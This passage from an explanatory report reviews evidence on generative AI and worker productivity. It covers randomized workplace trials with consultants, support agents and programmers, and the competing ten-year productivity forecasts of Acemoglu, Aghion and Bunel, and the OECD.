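The fourth study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested whether AI helps equally with different parts of a skilled job. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran two experiments with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, where three of the nine authors worked. They randomly gave some of the consultants GPT-4, a more capable model than the one in the writing trial.

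The first experiment used tasks that GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher, according to the investor Tunguz's summary of the 2023 working paper. These gains shouldn't be added together, because people who work faster can also finish more tasks.

For the second experiment, the researchers chose a task that looked similar but was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to analyze business data and recommend a strategy, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task "jagged" because people can't easily tell from how hard a task looks which side it is on.

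Exposure-based forecasts usually count tasks that AI can't do as unaffected. In the second experiment, AI worsened performance on such a task because people used it anyway and some trusted it. The researchers deliberately chose both the suitable tasks and the one unsuitable task, so the experiments don't show how often this happens at work or whether the 40% gain is typical.

### Less experienced workers gained most

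In all four studies, weaker or less experienced workers gained more than their colleagues, though the evidence varies a lot in strength and is strongest for the customer-support agents. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues an hour with the tool, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool spread the methods of the best agents, whose chats it was trained on. Some of the gain seems to have come from learning, because when the tool broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it. However, outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

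In the writing trial, people who had done badly on the first task got better grades with ChatGPT and also saved time. People who had done well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.49 in the control group and 0.25 in the ChatGPT group, roughly as one would expect if many people of differing ability handed in text from the same chatbot. On the suitable tasks, performance rose 43% for the weaker consultants and 17% for the stronger ones. The programming trial's result on experience was statistically weak (p = 0.06) and came from only 70 people.

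All these comparisons are between people in the same job. Even novice consultants are highly paid, and nearly everyone in the writing trial had a college degree, so the results don't imply that AI helps low-paid occupations more than high-paid ones. Goldman's exposure estimates were much higher for legal work than for construction, which suggested something closer to the opposite.

AI tools can also make the best workers perform worse. The most skilled support agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their issues with the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. In a later experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the weakest fifth of support agents replied about 12% faster with AI, while the strongest fifth replied about 9% slower and had more customers come back within ten minutes.

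The average gain depends on how experienced the workers in the sample are. By industry estimates, 60% of contact-center agents leave each year, so these workplaces always have many beginners. An employer with the same tool and a more experienced workforce should expect a smaller gain.

### How two results became 27%

These studies used different units, which forecasters had to reconcile before using the results. A 40% cut in the time a task takes is a 67% rise in output per hour, because someone can do ten tasks in the time that six used to take. The table gives the main result of each study both as a cut in time per task and as a rise in output per hour, ignoring any change in quality.

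| Study | Time saved per task | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang, later version | 40% | 67% |
| Peng and colleagues | 56% | 126% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2023 version | 12% | 14% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, suitable tasks | 25% | 34% |

The 2023 version of the customer-support study put the average gain at 14%, slightly below the later 15%. This is the figure that entered the best-known forecast of 2024, the one published in a journal the following year by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He needed a typical cost saving for tasks done with AI, and took the average of the writing trial and the customer-support study:

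(40% + 14%) / 2 = 27%

The 40% is a saving in time, while the 14% is a gain in output per hour. This difference matters little for the estimate of labor cost savings, because converting both figures to time saved gives an average of 26%, which makes 27% reasonable. Converting both to output per hour would give an average of 40%.

The choice of studies matters much more. Adding the programming trial would have raised the average of the reported figures to 37%. By Hulten's theorem, the economy-wide gain is proportional to the cost saving, so Acemoglu's forecast would have been roughly halved by using the customer-support result alone and raised by nearly half by using the writing result alone. A simple average also gives a half-hour writing exercise the same weight as months of ordinary work, and neither study drew its tasks at random from all the work that AI might do.

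The 27% was also measured with the models of the time, GPT-3 in the support firm and GPT-3.5 in the writing trial. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 professionals either one of 13 models or no AI. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about another 8%, though AI helped much less with tasks that involved several steps in other software.

Even a perfect estimate of the saving per task doesn't show how much of the economy that saving applies to. Peng and colleagues noted that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned about 2% of US GDP in 2021. If AI cut the cost of everything those workers do by 55.8%, Hulten's theorem would give a gain of about 1.1%. If it did so for only a quarter of their work, the gain would be about 0.3%. The trial is equally compatible with both figures, because it measured one task and didn't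 measure how often programmers do similar work.

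## One formula and two answers in 2024

In April 2024, Acemoglu used a formula that multiplies four inputs to combine the saving per task with estimates of how much of the economy it applies to. In the published version, he concludes that AI will raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In June 2024, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 6.8%. The results differ only because they chose different values for the inputs.

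### From Hulten's theorem to four inputs

*How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018), a paper on the links between industries, gives Hulten's theorem for an economy with many industries:

TFP growth = sum over industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × industry's productivity growth

The weights add up to more than 1 because industries sell to one another. Suppose a farm sells $40 of wheat to a bakery, which sells $100 of bread. GDP is $100, since the price of the bread includes the wheat. But the weights are 0.4 for the farm and 1 for the bakery. If both become 10% more productive, TFP rises by 4% + 10% = 14%. The bakery gains twice, because it needs less wheat for each loaf and the wheat is cheaper.

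Acemoglu applied the theorem to tasks. Each task counts only for the value it adds, so the weights add up to 1:

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks done with AI × average cost saving on those tasks

If 5% of an economy's costs go on tasks that AI makes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources. For a small change in a competitive economy, that saving is nearly the whole effect. After a large change, people and firms buy different things, so estimates based on the original cost shares become less accurate.

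Nobody can observe either of these quantities ten years ahead, so Acemoglu split each into two parts. The first is the share of GDP from exposed tasks, multiplied by the fraction of those tasks for which AI will be profitable. The second is the saving in labor costs, multiplied by labor's share of all costs. The labor share is necessary because the experiments measured workers' time, and a firm also pays for computers and offices. Acemoglu adjusted it for how exposed different industries are to AI. The full formula is therefore:

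TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share profitable to automate × labor cost saving × adjusted labor share

With Acemoglu's inputs, firms use AI for 4.6% of the economy and save 14.4% of the cost there:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, they use it for 30% of the economy and save 22.8%:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.30 × 0.228 = 0.068, or 6.8%

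These are ten-year totals for TFP, equal to about 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year. Once firms have added capital in proportion to output, Aghion and Bunel's gain in labor productivity would be about 1.1 points a year, not far below Goldman Sachs's 1.5. Acemoglu also allowed for extra capital, estimating that GDP would rise over the decade by 0.93% to 1.16% if investment grew modestly and by 1.4% to 1.56% if it boomed.

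### Where the factor of ten comes from

The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the two sets of assumptions and lets readers try their own inputs. The table adds a column showing Acemoglu's forecast with only one input changed.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's forecast with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
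| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Adjusted labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | |

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, exposure accounts for 47% of the gap, profitability for 33%, the cost saving for 17% and the labor share for 3%. No single input differs by anywhere near a factor of ten, but the formula multiplies the inputs, so errors in them compound. Raising all four by a factor of only 1.8 would also make the answer about ten times as large.

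**Exposure.** Acemoglu's figure, 19.9% before rounding, comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks a language model could make much faster. A second task-based study, by Gmyrek and colleagues, found 18.5% in advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who started from the abilities that jobs require. Most office jobs require some ability that AI also has, so this method gives a higher figure. Aghion and Bunel acknowledged that it doesn't measure a share of GDP, and assumed that the share would be similar to their 60%.

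This is the weakest step in their calculation. The cost savings in the formula come from tasks that AI does well, so they should apply only to those tasks, and both task-based studies put their share near 20%. Measures of exposure can differ widely even within one study. Goldman Sachs's report estimated that about two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure to AI, but that AI could replace only a quarter of the work.

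**Profitability.** The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that at current costs, US firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel objected that computer vision may be a poor guide to generative AI, and that keeping the share at 23% for ten years implies AI won't get cheaper.

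Svanberg and colleagues also projected how the profitable share would change if costs fell. Aghion and Bunel combined these projections with an estimate that the cost of computing was falling by 22% a year, which brought the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs fell by half every year, it would reach about 80%. Their argument is stronger, since a forecast for 2034 shouldn't use the costs of 2024. However, their 50% figure is for computer vision, and computing is only part of what a firm pays to introduce AI.

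Acemoglu left the programming trial out of his 27% average cost saving because its task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it. They also replaced the support agents' 14% gain with 25%, about the level it reached after the first few months. Their three figures, 55.8%, 40% and 25%, average about 40%.

The two papers use different labor shares only because Aghion and Bunel took theirs, 57%, from Acemoglu's first draft, which forecast a TFP gain of 0.71%. The published version uses 53.5%, and that change alone lowers the forecast to 0.66%.

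Aghion and Bunel called 0.68 points a year their median estimate, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. But that estimate uses a 40% cost saving, the highest value they considered, and 60% exposure, close to their highest value of 68%. With the midpoint of each input's range instead, the formula gives about 0.43 points a year. Accepting their argument about falling costs but keeping Acemoglu's other inputs gives 0.14.

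They also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, when factories reorganized around electric motors. In the US it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with the spread of information technology after 1995. If AI matched these booms, it would add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. The formula's 1.1 points, after conversion to labor productivity, falls inside that range. But the comparison assumes that AI will be as important as electricity or computing, which is much of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

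### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. An easy task has a clear measure of success. A support agent who resets a password knows at once whether it worked. A lawyer who advises a client to settle may never find out whether a trial would have gone better, and the right advice depends on details of the case. Acemoglu argued that AI has to learn hard tasks like this from what people usually do, so he expected smaller savings on them.

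He classified nearly three-quarters of the work that firms would do with AI as easy and the rest as hard. His lower estimate implies a labor cost saving of about 7% on the hard tasks, a quarter of the saving on easy ones:

(0.0336 × 0.27 + 0.0126 × 0.07) × 0.535 = 0.0053, or 0.53%

The customer-support study partly supports this argument. The tool could learn more from the best agents than from the average one only because the company recorded which agents performed best, and such records often don't exist for hard tasks. But the boundary between easy and hard tasks moves as models improve, and Acemoglu drew it in 2024. The correction also affects the forecast less than the other disagreements do. It lowers the forecast by a fifth, while the choice of exposure measure changes it by a factor of three.

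### Objections to the small forecast

The formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work. Acemoglu points out that electricity and the internet also created new products and new kinds of jobs, but he leaves these out for three reasons. New products and jobs are hard to measure, and the studies of exposure don't cover them. He also doubts that many useful new tasks will appear quickly, because AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. Finally, better results may require new institutions and regulation.

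Acemoglu believes that much larger gains are possible if the industry changes direction and builds tools that give reliable information to electricians, nurses and teachers. But he didn't know what the new tasks would be: "I don't think we know those yet," he said in *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, an MIT article about his research. That is a fair reason not to estimate their effect, but leaving them out has the same result as assuming that they add nothing. The estimate of "no more than 0.66%" therefore covers only savings on existing tasks and doesn't rule out larger gains from new ones.

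New products can also raise GDP without making people better off. In an illustrative calculation, Acemoglu supposed that AI would expand social media, digital advertising, and spending on cyberattacks and defenses against them. He estimated that this could add as much as 2% to GDP, more than his forecast for ordinary uses of AI, while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72%. He based the welfare loss on a study of social media, so the figure is at best a rough guide for advertising and cyberattacks.

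Another objection is that AI may speed up science and invention, as the Brookings essay of 2023 had argued. Aghion and Bunel left this out as well, and said their estimate might be too low as a result. Their examples were AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which suggests new materials. They also said the effect might not arrive within ten years, because someone has to make and test each of the millions of materials an AI system might propose. Acemoglu didn't try to estimate the effects of a technological revolution. He couldn't completely rule one out but had so far seen no evidence of one.

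A third criticism is that the formula holds AI's abilities fixed. The exposure estimate describes the language models of 2023, and the 27% saving comes from even older tools. Merali argued in 2024 that repeating the same experiments with newer models would show larger gains. Merali later replaced the 27% with a gain of 175%, to allow for a decade of better models, and got a productivity gain of about 20%. That total matches the product of the exposed share, the 175% gain and a labor share of 0.57, so it includes no reduction for tasks where AI would be unprofitable.

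Acemoglu's point about easy tasks is a partial reply, because researchers tend to choose experiments in which AI has a good chance of helping. A saving measured on those tasks could be too low for future models but too high for the average exposed task. Nobody knows whether these two errors cancel out, but the first grows with each better model, so the assumption of fixed capability is much harder to defend at the end of a decade than in the first year.

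Aghion and Bunel also considered that weak competition, which the formula leaves out, might make their forecast too high. A few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI developers need, and could keep new competitors out. The two economists think something similar happened after the internet boom, when the largest technology firms grew so dominant that they discouraged innovative rivals and slowed growth.

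### When industries gain unequally

The formula treats the economy as a single pool of tasks. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) instead estimated gains industry by industry in *Miracle or Myth*, a paper for the OECD. They forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. Their forecast falls between the two earlier ones, closer to Aghion and Bunel's.

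For each industry, the OECD economists multiplied a 30% gain per task by the industry's exposure to AI and by the share of firms expected to use it. They based their adoption estimates on the spread of electricity, computers and the internet, and assumed adoption would reach 23% in the low case and 40% in the high case. The high case also assumed more capable AI, with extra software built on the language models of 2023. Projected gains over the decade ranged from 1–2% in farming, fishing and mining to 15–20% in finance, information technology and professional services, according to *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a column by the same economists.

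The OECD economists' forecast was higher partly because they didn't multiply by labor's share. In a later brief, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), they explained that someone who finishes a task sooner also frees the desk and the computer, so saving time saves capital as well as labor. Without the labor share, Acemoglu's inputs would give 1.24% instead of 0.66%. The argument is reasonable for a computer that someone else can use in the freed time, but weaker for an office whose rent stays the same.

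The 30% figure in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI* was fairly cautious. The seven studies in the paper's appendix average 37%, or 31% without those on coding. Those averages mix time savings with increases in output. Converting everything to output per hour raises the average without coding to 41%.

Estimating industries separately also made it possible to include the Baumol effect. When productivity grows faster in one industry than in the rest, that industry's products become cheaper. If people don't buy much more of them, the industry's share of spending falls, and its gains add less to overall productivity growth.

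Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and people want software and nursing care in equal amounts. At first, 50 workers each produce one unit of software and the other 50 each produce one unit of care. AI then doubles what a software worker can produce. People have no use for more software without more care, so about 17 software workers become nurses, and the economy produces 67 units of each. Output has risen by a third, while software's share of spending has fallen from half to a third. If people had instead kept spending half their money on software, output would have risen by 41%. Even if software took no work, the economy could produce at most 100 units of each, because every unit of care would still take one worker.

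Keeping workers in the fast-improving industry would make the Baumol effect worse. In this example, the economy would have 100 units of software and 50 of care, and the extra software would be worthless. Filippucci and colleagues show that the result is general. They also show that it depends on what people want. If software could replace care, people would spend more on software as it got cheaper, and the total would rise faster.

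The OECD economists' slides *Miracle or Myth* (2025) report that TFP in American manufacturing of computers and other electronic products rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Multiplying 800% by the original share would suggest that this one industry raised national TFP by about 18%, which is far too much, because Hulten's theorem works only for small changes.

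The Baumol effect matters more when AI's gains are uneven across industries. The OECD economists tested an extreme case in which productivity doubles in the few most exposed industries and rises 14% elsewhere, while demand barely responds to prices and workers can't change industry. The effect then cut the total gain by a third. In another case, AI combined with robots also helped manual industries, and the effect disappeared. The Baumol effect hardly matters for a forecast as small as Acemoglu's. It is a stronger objection to forecasts of very large gains in office work alone, because construction and personal care would come to make up more of the economy.

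The later G7 brief also shows that the same AI could affect countries differently. The five most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the US economy but only around 15% of Japan's, Italy's or Germany's. The economists forecast that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth in the US and UK, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where they also expected slower adoption.

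### Ten years without a timetable

The formula gives a total for the end of the decade. Dividing by ten turns it into an average yearly rate, but the formula doesn't imply that the gains arrive evenly. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few firms remain to adopt them. The G7 brief uses such curves, in which between 30% and about 60% of firms in the US and several other countries use AI in their core business by 2034. If productivity follows adoption, far more of the gains will arrive in the middle of the decade than at the beginning.

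Forecasts that rely partly on the history of electricity also disagree about when the gains from AI will begin. Aghion and Bunel noted that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. They counted from the 1990s, when machine learning became the leading approach to AI, and concluded that the gains should begin within a few years. Goldman Sachs's twenty-year lag, counted from ChatGPT, would end in 2042. The two dates differ by well over a decade because the forecasts count from different inventions.

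This makes the two 2024 forecasts harder to test than their tenfold gap suggests. If the gains arrive evenly from the start of 2024, Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply that AI will have raised TFP by about 2% by the end of 2026, and Acemoglu's imply 0.2%. If only a tenth of the decade's gains arrive by then, the figures are 0.7% and 0.07%. A measured gain of 0.7% would already exceed Acemoglu's limit for the whole decade, but it could mean either that Aghion and Bunel's forecast was right and the gains started slowly, or that it was three times too high. A measured gain of 0.2% would fit Acemoglu's forecast with even progress, but it could also fit Aghion and Bunel's if most firms had yet to use AI for the tasks where it is profitable.

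## Workplace trials from 2024 to 2026

Forecasters in 2024 based their estimates of savings per task on a handful of early studies, including a half-hour writing exercise. Over the next two years, researchers ran larger and longer trials with newer tools. Most of these trials involved programmers, because software companies keep detailed records of programmers' work. The programmers usually wrote more code with AI, but the amount of finished software rose much less. In one trial, experienced developers took longer with AI but believed it had saved them time.

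### Copilot at three companies and a test at Google

The largest of the randomized trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave GitHub Copilot to some developers before the rest. The others got it seven months later at Microsoft and four months later at Accenture. The manufacturer introduced the tool over two months, and some teams got it up to six weeks before others.

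Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) combined the three experiments in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found that developers using Copilot completed 26% more tasks. They measured tasks by counting pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. The results varied between companies, and the standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

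According to Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, an article from MIT's business school, the 26% increase applies to developers who used the tool, and only about 60% did so after a year. If the other 40% gained nothing, output across all the developers would rise by about 16%. As in the 2023 studies, less experienced people gained more. Recent hires and junior developers completed 27% to 39% more tasks, and senior developers completed 8% to 13% more. The economists, two of whom worked for Microsoft, didn't have access to the code, so they couldn't judge its quality.

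*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google in the summer of 2024. The researchers gave 96 of the company's engineers the same assignment, randomly decided who could use three AI features, and measured how long the work took. The engineers had to add a logging service to ten existing files, which meant searching unfamiliar code, editing it and updating the tests. Those with the AI features took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide. The saving was well under half that in the 2023 Copilot trial, which used a much simpler task. A 21% cut in time equals a 27% rise in output per hour, close to the rise in the number of tasks completed at the three companies.

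### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 software developers who already knew their code extremely well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Their projects were open-source, meaning anyone can read the code and propose changes to it. On average they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code.

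The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a random draw decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They didn't have to use AI if they didn't expect it to help.

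Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast a 24% time saving, and after the trial they still thought AI had saved them 20%. Outside economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and outside machine learning specialists 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

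Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Many said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well, which may help explain the contrast with Google, where the code was new to everyone. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, but the trial was too small to separate their effects.

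When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, but the tasks took 19% longer. Other studies that measure productivity in lines of code could therefore report a large gain even when the work takes longer.

The trial shows that people can be wrong about even the direction of AI's effect on their own work. It had 16 participants, who used the tools of early 2025, so it can't show that AI slows programmers in general, and the researchers expected better results on new or unfamiliar projects. Such misjudgments are a serious problem for surveys of time saved. When METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own employees, many of whom knew about the earlier mistake, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or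 they may have overcorrected.

### Measuring newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers used agents, AI tools that can carry out a whole task with little supervision. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

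The change from 19% slower to 18% faster suggests that the tools had improved or that people had learned to use them. But METR considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

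Leaving out tasks that AI would speed up makes the measured saving too low. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for two of them without affecting the rest. The true saving is 10%, but the measured saving is zero if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to report how long any single task had taken.

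METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a cheaper method with the opposite bias. The analysis covers 5,305 sessions in which seven METR employees used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time the employees had spent, depending on the person.

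METR treats these ratios as rough upper limits because people use an agent mainly where they expect it to help, and also for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one employee, such optional work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. Building a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours gives a ratio of 30, but if nobody would have spent five hours on it, most of that time was not actually saved.

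Giving everyone the same task avoids both problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains AI models. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show AI's total effect. Its task also had an exact measure of success, the kind of task Acemoglu expected AI to learn most easily. But it is good evidence that better models still make people faster on such tasks.

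### From a faster task to a finished product

When AI speeds up one task, the percentage of time saved on the whole job is smaller. For example, a software project might need 100 hours, including 40 for writing code and 20 for reviewing it. If AI halves the writing time, the project takes 20% less time. If review also takes 50% longer because the AI's code is harder to check, the saving falls to 10%.

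| Hours | Writing code | Review | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| AI halves writing time | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Review also takes 50% longer | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| AI writes code instantly, review takes 50% longer | 0 | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Even if AI wrote the code instantly, this project would take only 30% less time, because people would still have to plan, test and review. Acemoglu's formula partly accounts for this by including the share of work exposed to AI, but it doesn't account for AI slowing down other tasks.

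The share of working time spent on a task has to be measured before people had AI. METR's transcript study gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would take 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so the researcher is 2.5 times as productive. But if coding took up half of an eight-hour day before AI, the same speed-up cuts the day's work from eight hours to five, and the researcher is only 1.6 times as productive.

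Delays can also build up when different people write and review the code. Suppose a team writes 8 code changes a week and its reviewers can review 10. If AI doubles the number written to 16, the team finishes 10, which is 25% more than before. If each review also takes 25% longer, the reviewers can review only 8, and the team finishes no more than it did without AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined about 300 million records of work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Assistants that suggest code raised pull requests by 5%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Agents raised pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%.

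Finished work didn't rise significantly with either kind of tool. The economists counted completed tasks whose code had gone into use, as well as whole features and projects. For agents, their data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. They found no sign that the average task had grown, a change that could have hidden a gain. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

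The study wasn't a randomized trial, so its results could be wrong if early adopters differed from other firms in ways that affected their growth. The results also cover whole firms, including people who rarely used the tools. But both problems affect the figures for both code and finished work, so they don't easily explain the gap between the two.

Code that passes automated tests may still not be good enough to use. According to METR's research notes, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

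Even a very large rise in code can imply a moderate gain in overall work. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, and METR (2026) estimated from this how much more its researchers were achieving. The calculation treats research as a combination of coding and other work, and assumes that people divide their time between them in the best way. In its simplest version:

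overall gain = (increase in code)^(coding's original share of the work)

If coding was originally a third of the work, eight times as much code makes a researcher twice as productive, because the cube root of 8 is 2. METR's estimate was somewhat above 2. The calculated gain changes little if coding can replace other work more easily than the simplest version assumes, and with a one-third share it is still 2 if substitution is twice as easy. However, the calculation assumes the extra code is as useful as the old code, which is doubtful given what happened at the 718 firms.

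### Sales, product ideas and profits

Outside programming, several trials measured outcomes closer to what businesses want, such as sales. The most detailed, Fang, Yuan and colleagues' *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2026), covers seven randomized experiments at a large international shopping site between September 2023 and June 2024. The largest involved tens of millions of users or products. The site kept prices and other inputs the same, so an increase in sales meant it was getting more from the same resources.

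A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%. Better interpretation of searches and AI-written product descriptions each raised sales by about 2% to 3%, while AI-written advertising titles had no detectable effect. The gain depended partly on what AI replaced. Without the chatbot, shoppers had no live help before buying, whereas the site's search already used an older kind of machine learning.

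Four of the applications together brought in about $5 more per consumer each year. More visitors bought something, but the average order barely grew. Customers didn't return more products or give lower ratings, so the AI doesn't appear to have pushed them into purchases they regretted.

These gains are harder to extrapolate to a whole economy than time savings are. Some of the extra sales probably came from other retailers, and Fang and colleagues point out that competition could cancel part of the benefit once everyone uses the same tools. The site's managers had also picked the applications they thought most promising. One author worked for the company, and two others were its consultants.

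In a trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, employees developed product ideas alone or in pairs, some with AI and some without. Individuals with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. This could halve the labor needed for such a session, but a company makes money only from the few ideas it goes on to develop and sell.

In Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser and found no average effect on profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well tended to benefit, while those who had been struggling did worse. In the 2023 studies, by contrast, weaker workers usually gained most. The difference may be due to how the AI was used. A support agent can send a suggested reply as it stands, but a shop owner who asks how to raise profits has to decide which suggestions suit the business and then find the money and time to carry them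 out.

### Whether gains have grown with better models

Models improved greatly between 2022 and 2025, so one might expect later trials to show larger gains. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) looked for this trend in 14 studies of programmers' productivity published in those years. To combine studies that measured time with studies that counted code, they expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

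The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If programmers' results follow a bell curve, an average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The company and open-source figures can't be distinguished from zero, but they come from only three and four studies, so they don't rule out useful gains.

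Maier and colleagues then added the studies one at a time in order of publication. The average effect settled near 0.33 and didn't grow. They suggest that better models may therefore not be the main source of productivity gains. The flat average is weak evidence for that, because a running average responds slowly to new results. If twelve studies average 0.30 and the next two average 0.60, the overall average rises only to 0.34. A shift toward studies in real workplaces, where the effects are smaller, could also hide gains from better models.

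Six of the 14 studies tested GitHub Copilot, two tested Cursor, and six tested various other AI systems. All 14 appeared by the end of 2025, so they don't measure the effects of 2026's agents.

Measured productivity gains did grow with newer tools in comparisons that kept the task or setting roughly the same. In Chen and Stratton's data, agents increased pull requests more than assistants did. METR's returning developers were slower with AI at first and later appeared to be faster with it. In the November 2026 pilot, a newer model nearly doubled people's speed. Merali's earlier experiments showed the same pattern.

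Of these studies, only Chen and Stratton's also measured finished work, and it found no significant increase with assistants or agents. The trials therefore give forecasters a good reason to raise the 27% saving per task in Acemoglu's formula, but a weaker reason to raise the total TFP gain in proportion. With a saving of 50%, the formula gives a ten-year TFP gain of about 1.2% instead of 0.66%. If extra review uses up half of that saving, the gain falls to about 0.6%.

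## What firms and workers reported and recorded

AI's effect on a whole economy depends on how many people use it, how much time they save, and what they do with that time. Even a good workplace trial can't measure this, because the researchers choose the people and the tasks. By mid-2026 about two in five American workers used generative AI in a given week, and they reported time savings equal to about 2% of all hours worked. There is much less evidence that this time became extra output.

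### Who counts as a user

Estimates of how many Americans use AI at work in 2026 range from 13% to 63%, partly because pollsters count different people. The 63% figure comes from an August poll by SurveyMonkey (2026) and includes everyone who uses AI at work at all. Gallup counts people who use it at least a few times a year and reports daily use separately. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) gives Gallup's results for February.

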